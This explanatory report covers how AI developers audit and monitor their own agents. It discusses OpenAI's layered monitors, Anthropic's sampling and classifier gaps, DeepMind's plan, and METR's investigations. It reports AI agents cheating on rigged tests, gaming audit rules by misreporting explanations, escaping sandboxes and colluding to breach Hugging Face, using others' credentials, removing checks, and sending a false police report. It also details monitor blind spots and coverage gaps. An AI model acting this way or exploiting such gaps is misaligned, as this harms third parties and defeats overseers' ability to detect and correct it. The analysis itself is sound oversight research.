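Even when villages knew they would be audited, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and wouldn't have proved theft in court. Prosecutions were rare, and the main threat was embarrassment at a public meeting. Unexplained spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose heads faced re-election within two years, which fits the idea that audits deter more when the consequences of being caught are worse.

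Some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation but can't rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

Olken's experiment raised the risk of an audit from 4% to 100%, so it can't show what a rise from 1% to 2% would do. In the Gujarat experiment, doubling the number of inspections had little effect on pollution. An AI team that can review only a small share of transcripts should not expect random audits to deter as well as Olken's did.

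### Whether AI systems respond to audits

These models assume that the audited party responds to the chance of detection and that it knows or can learn the team's policy. Both assumptions are reasonable for people, such as researchers who know that failing a comprehension audit would delay their release. Neither matters for an AI agent that only makes mistakes, and the calculations for failures that occur by chance still apply. The difficult case is an agent that misbehaves in pursuit of a goal.

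Some evidence suggests that announcing a review changes what models do. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 programming tasks, each with one test that required a wrong answer. No correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 tasks when the instructions didn't mention a review, on six when they said a person would review the work, and on eight when they said an AI would.

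The notice may have reduced cheating for some reason other than fear of detection. An instruction not to write special cases for the tests, with no mention of review, reduced cheating to one task. Ghosh also told the model that its session was recorded, but gave it an extra tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. A model that feared detection might have used that tool to cheat. The model cheated on four tasks, none of them through the tool, compared with six when it had the notice but no such tool and 24 when it had no notice. It showed no sign of looking for places with less review, though the test could have missed a partial shift of cheating to the tool and covered only one model on one kind of task.

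Models can follow such incentives when told about them explicitly. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. An auditor checks some of these claims by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes. The checks are noisy, so even an honest claim loses points on average. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that a model calls important, the model can avoid losing points by calling nothing important.

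A simulated agent that maximised its score misreported 37% of the parts. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the report, the agent reported about 98% of the parts truthfully. Five language models also chose the report with the highest payoff almost every time, but only when Zhang and colleagues listed the payoff of each option. When the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less.

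An audit team would create the same incentive if it used agents' summaries of their own work to decide which transcripts to open. Random audits reduce that incentive, and the team may already do them to measure what its monitor misses.

Training could concentrate failures in cases that get little review, even if no agent reasons about audits. If a developer retrains its agents on reviewers' verdicts, the failures that reviewers catch should become rarer, while those they miss may not. After several rounds, most of the remaining failures could be in the kinds of transcript that reviewers seldom open or can't judge.

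A team that doesn't know whether failures are deliberate can compare the expected harm from being wrong either way. In the two-group example, if a failure were equally likely in any of the 500 cases, reviewing only the 3-unit cases would leave an expected harm of 1.6, compared with 1.71 for the balanced division. Against a party that knows the policy, the expected harms are 2 and 1.71, respectively. The balanced division is therefore better if the team thinks the chance that it faces such a party is more than about 29%.

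## Staged review at AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use AI models to review what their own agents do internally, and people examine only a tiny share of the cases. Two of the most serious incidents so far happened where the monitors were switched off or covered only a small sample. The share of the agents' work that a monitor covers may therefore matter as much as its threshold.

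### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that covered nearly all of its internal coding traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor used the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session after it ended, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, and then sent suspicious cases to people.

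IT Brief UK reports roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs. If there were at least 20 million runs, at most one in 20,000 raised an alert. With 50 million runs, the rate would be one in 50,000. At these rates, the 10,000 weekly transcripts in the running example would produce one alert every two to five weeks, whereas the example's strict threshold flags 30 transcripts a week.

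The ratio doesn't show how many failures the monitor missed. If the monitor had rated a failure as harmless in one of every 10,000 conversations, it would have missed at least 2,000 failures, twice the number of alerts, and the published figures would be the same. The ratio is also a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests.

IT Brief UK also reports that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, and that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The employee reports are a useful check because employees could notice problems without the monitor, but the strength of that check depends on the number of reports. With 30 reports, for example, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below about 10%, and only for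 the kinds of failure that employees notice and report.

### OpenAI's four layers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards and described the new system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. Cases pass through up to four automated layers before they reach a person.

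| Stage | What it examines | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Breadth |
| Layer 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Breadth, with some depth |
| Layer 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code | Depth |
| Layer 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Depth |
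| Human responders | The evidence behind an alert, and the affected systems | Depth |

OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. The technology news site Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The system therefore also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they do not flag.

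A single failure that the probes miss therefore has a 5% chance of reaching the model reviewer. If the probes miss 14 failures of the same kind, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is about 51%, and with 59 it is 95%. Like the random audits in the running example, the sample is likely to expose a common blind spot but unlikely to catch a rare disaster. A language model reads the sample, so it can be much larger than a team of people could manage. If the model reviewer has the same blind spot as the probes, the sample won't reveal it.

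Two workloads skip the probes and go directly to the model reviewer. One is internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The other is reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes. A language model reads every case in these workloads, so there is no unflagged majority to sample from. OpenAI is also moving towards checking these workloads at least every 30 minutes.

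When the model reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for cases that need intervention, such as an agent that has left its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to work in. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

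For sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the next layer compares the transcript with evidence from outside it. This can reveal failures that rereading the transcript would not, such as a mismatch between an agent's description of its actions and the network logs. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. That should help with failures visible only across several cases, but only if at least some of those cases looked suspicious enough to get a report.

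#### How misses add up

Each layer reduces the number of false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. Suppose each of four layers passes on 90% of the failures it receives and 10% of the sound cases. In the running example, about 13 of the week's 20 failures would reach people, along with one false alarm, and the other seven failures would be discarded before anyone saw them. Reviewers would have seven hours for each of the 14 cases, far more than they need.

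A team in that position should loosen the layers or spend the spare hours on random audits. Real layers will probably separate cases less well than this, because when one model flags a harmless transcript, the next is likely to flag it too.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. In its tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI says part of the difference arose because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol.

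OpenAI also tries not to train agents to hide from the monitors. If a training example triggers an alert, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. It had found in earlier research that penalising models for reasoning that revealed misconduct could teach them to conceal the misconduct instead of stopping it. The precaution reduces the risk that the failures remaining after training will mostly be ones reviewers can't see. But OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, which could weaken the evidence that the later layers depend on.

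### How quickly people respond

When OpenAI has paging switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected workload automatically.

False alarms limit how often OpenAI can interrupt people. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other workloads page people only during working hours, and those from internal Codex traffic don't page anyone. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The pause would make waiting for a person less dangerous, but a false alarm would then interrupt useful work.

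Whether 15 minutes is fast enough depends on the failure. Some of the harm windows in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark were only about two messages long, and an agent can easily send two messages in 15 minutes. An attack that develops over several days leaves much more time to intervene.

To test its new system on an attack of that kind, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents.

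The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it strengthened the monitors, so the replay shows more about how they handle a familiar attack than a new one. It also leaves out the possibility that the monitors aren't running, although OpenAI had not activated its misalignment monitors for the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the real incident began.

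An incident during a training run in September is better evidence. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. One confirmed failure was enough to halt the work, as the first aim of review requires. But a single success doesn't show how often the monitors miss such escapes.

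The version of the system that covers some customers' use of the models relies less on human review and doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause a conversation and show the user what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but they then have to provide the expert time to review them.

### Work that nobody reviewed

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of OpenAI's monitoring as it was before the expansion. It was carried out by two outside researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Their findings include a gap that may have left about 10% of the Codex traffic due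 for monitoring unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI.

OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The researchers did not test the expanded system, so their findings don't show how much it covers.

If failures were spread evenly, a 10% gap in the monitor's coverage would lower the share of failures it flags in the running example only from 70% to 63%. If the failures were all in the gap, the monitor would flag none of them. Random audits would miss them too if the team sampled only from monitored transcripts, so the team has to sample from a list of everything the agents did.

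The exercise also shows that experts can do more useful work than reading another transcript. Two people working 40 hours a week for three weeks spend about 240 hours. In the running example, that would be enough time for about 350 transcript reviews. Reviewers might find several failures, but they would be unlikely to discover why the monitor had never received some of the transcripts. Finding and fixing that fault improves the monitor's coverage every week afterwards.

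Anthropic had a longer gap in a different safeguard, the classifiers that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A classifier that isn't running raises no alerts, so a team that only watches for alerts may mistake the gap for good behaviour. Sending known test cases through each route at regular intervals would make a missing alert easier to notice.

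### Anthropic's review after the fact

In an August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July, Anthropic described how it monitors its internal agents. Automated monitors read transcripts after the work is done (Diario TI, 2026). The monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor, as trusted monitors often are. A separate monitor searches training data for cases where a model has cheated to earn a reward, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

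The company says most high-risk internal use takes place where these monitors operate, but it gives no percentages. For some of the traffic, the monitors read only a sample, reportedly 0.2%, or 20 out of 10,000 transcripts. A single failure has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample, and about 1,500 transcripts would have to fail for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

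Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and these incidents occurred in the traffic from which the sample was drawn. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. If each incident took up one run, a 0.2% sample had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Spending one minute of human time on each run would have taken 2,350 hours, so software presumably did most of the later review.

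That review shows how a known failure can justify a search that would have seemed excessive beforehand. Its findings still depend on how well the reviewers recognise an incident. The letter asks which models, period and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, readers can't tell how much to infer from the other 141,003 runs.

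#### What METR found

METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring twice. In March, David Rein spent three weeks testing part of it and found gaps in coverage, one of which Anthropic closed within 24 hours. In October, METR reviewed the August risk report. It agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to strong safeguards. It also found that human review ran days behind.

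Such a delay matters most to a team that wants to stop harm. In the running example, the agents complete another 4,300 transcripts in three days. Diario TI describes a real case in which a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. By then it was too late for reviewers to stop the report, though they could still investigate the cause.

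METR also found that giving a monitor more to read can make it worse. In an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it was given the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it wasn't. The reasoning may have made the actions sound justified. This is only one incident, and reasoning can also reveal intentions that aren't clear from the actions alone. A team with enough compute could run the monitor both ways and investigate when the results differ.

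Since the period covered by the risk report, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training has resumed, but some of these environments remain paused until people have reviewed them. When work must wait for review, a shortage of reviewers delays it, rather than letting unreviewed work build up as in after-the-fact review.

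### Google DeepMind's prototype

Google DeepMind published its plan for controlling internal agents in June 2026. The plan treats agents as possible insider threats, much like employees who might be disloyal. It proposes measuring a monitoring system by the share of activity it covers, how well it detects failures and how quickly the response follows.

A prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after agents had completed them. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, not hostile intent. Reviewers therefore have to work out why an agent broke a rule as well as confirm that it did. Working out why usually takes longer, as the auditors in the sabotage study found when they tried to distinguish deliberate flaws from honest mistakes.

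The prototype became the basis for a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark. DeepMind has not specified which other parts of its plan are in use. Diario TI found no published outside test of DeepMind's system comparable to METR's tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, Google has had some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered capabilities, alignment and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives one of the assessment's conclusions, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people knowing.

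### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an unusually clear example of depth. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on this one case at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They studied the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The report is available as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

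If all three worked eight hours on each of the six days, the investigation took 144 hours on site, almost a week and a half of the running example's budget. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Reading all of them in 144 hours would leave about seven seconds for each. Even in a deep investigation of a large incident, reviewers therefore have to choose between breadth and depth.

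A brief review could have found that something was wrong. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, so three randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one participant. A reviewer would still have had to recognise the misconduct, but with so many agents involved, reading a few more transcripts would have made up for some misses. OpenAI had no active monitors on those evaluations, which was a bigger obstacle to early detection than a lack of depth.

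A reviewer with one transcript and 41 minutes would have been much less likely to understand the incident. The transcript might show an agent reading instructions from a message board, but the reviewer would need the board and other agents' records to see how many agents were involved and how the plan had developed. A reviewer who knew the outcome could still have misjudged the motive. The agents reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database, which looks like an attempt to steal the answers, but METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The two motives call for different fixes, because hiding the answers more securely would not remove an agent's interest in the scorer.

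The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and the company could redact information. They said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers have to rely on that assurance because outsiders can't inspect the same records.

OpenAI also uses computing power to study failures in depth before they occur in real work. A December 2026 post from the company describes auditor agents that change a model's task or environment, observe the response and adjust the next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacements for lost records. This method can reveal failures too rare to appear in routine traffic, but it can't show how common they are because the auditors create the conditions in which a model may fail.

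### Figures the companies have not reported

To judge these systems, an outsider would need to know how many failures they miss. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI acknowledged in December that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

Measuring the miss rate by human sampling alone would take a very large amount of reviewer time. To show with 95% confidence that missed failures were no more common than the alerts it reported in March, at most one in 20,000 conversations, OpenAI would need about 60,000 random reviews that found nothing, even if reviewers never missed a failure. At 41 minutes each, that is 41,000 hours. Planting known failures would take far less time but would test only for kinds of failure that somebody had anticipated.

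The reported figures on human review also cover how soon it starts, but include little on how long it takes. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months come to about 46 a week. If each took 41 minutes, one person could handle them in 31 hours a week. At four hours each, they would take 184 hours a week, enough work for a small team. Without the time per case, it is impossible to tell whether a company has spare reviewers for more cases or needs a stricter threshold so they can examine each one properly.

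The accounts also don't compare different ways of dividing the same human hours. OpenAI's test compares only the quality of monitors built on different models. A company could plant the same failures in several batches of ordinary transcripts, set a different threshold for each batch, and give reviewers 100 hours per batch. It could then choose the threshold that led reviewers to confirm the most failures. It could test the 5% random share in the same way, by counting how many failures the probes missed at 1%, 5% and 10%, and how many hours the extra reviews took.
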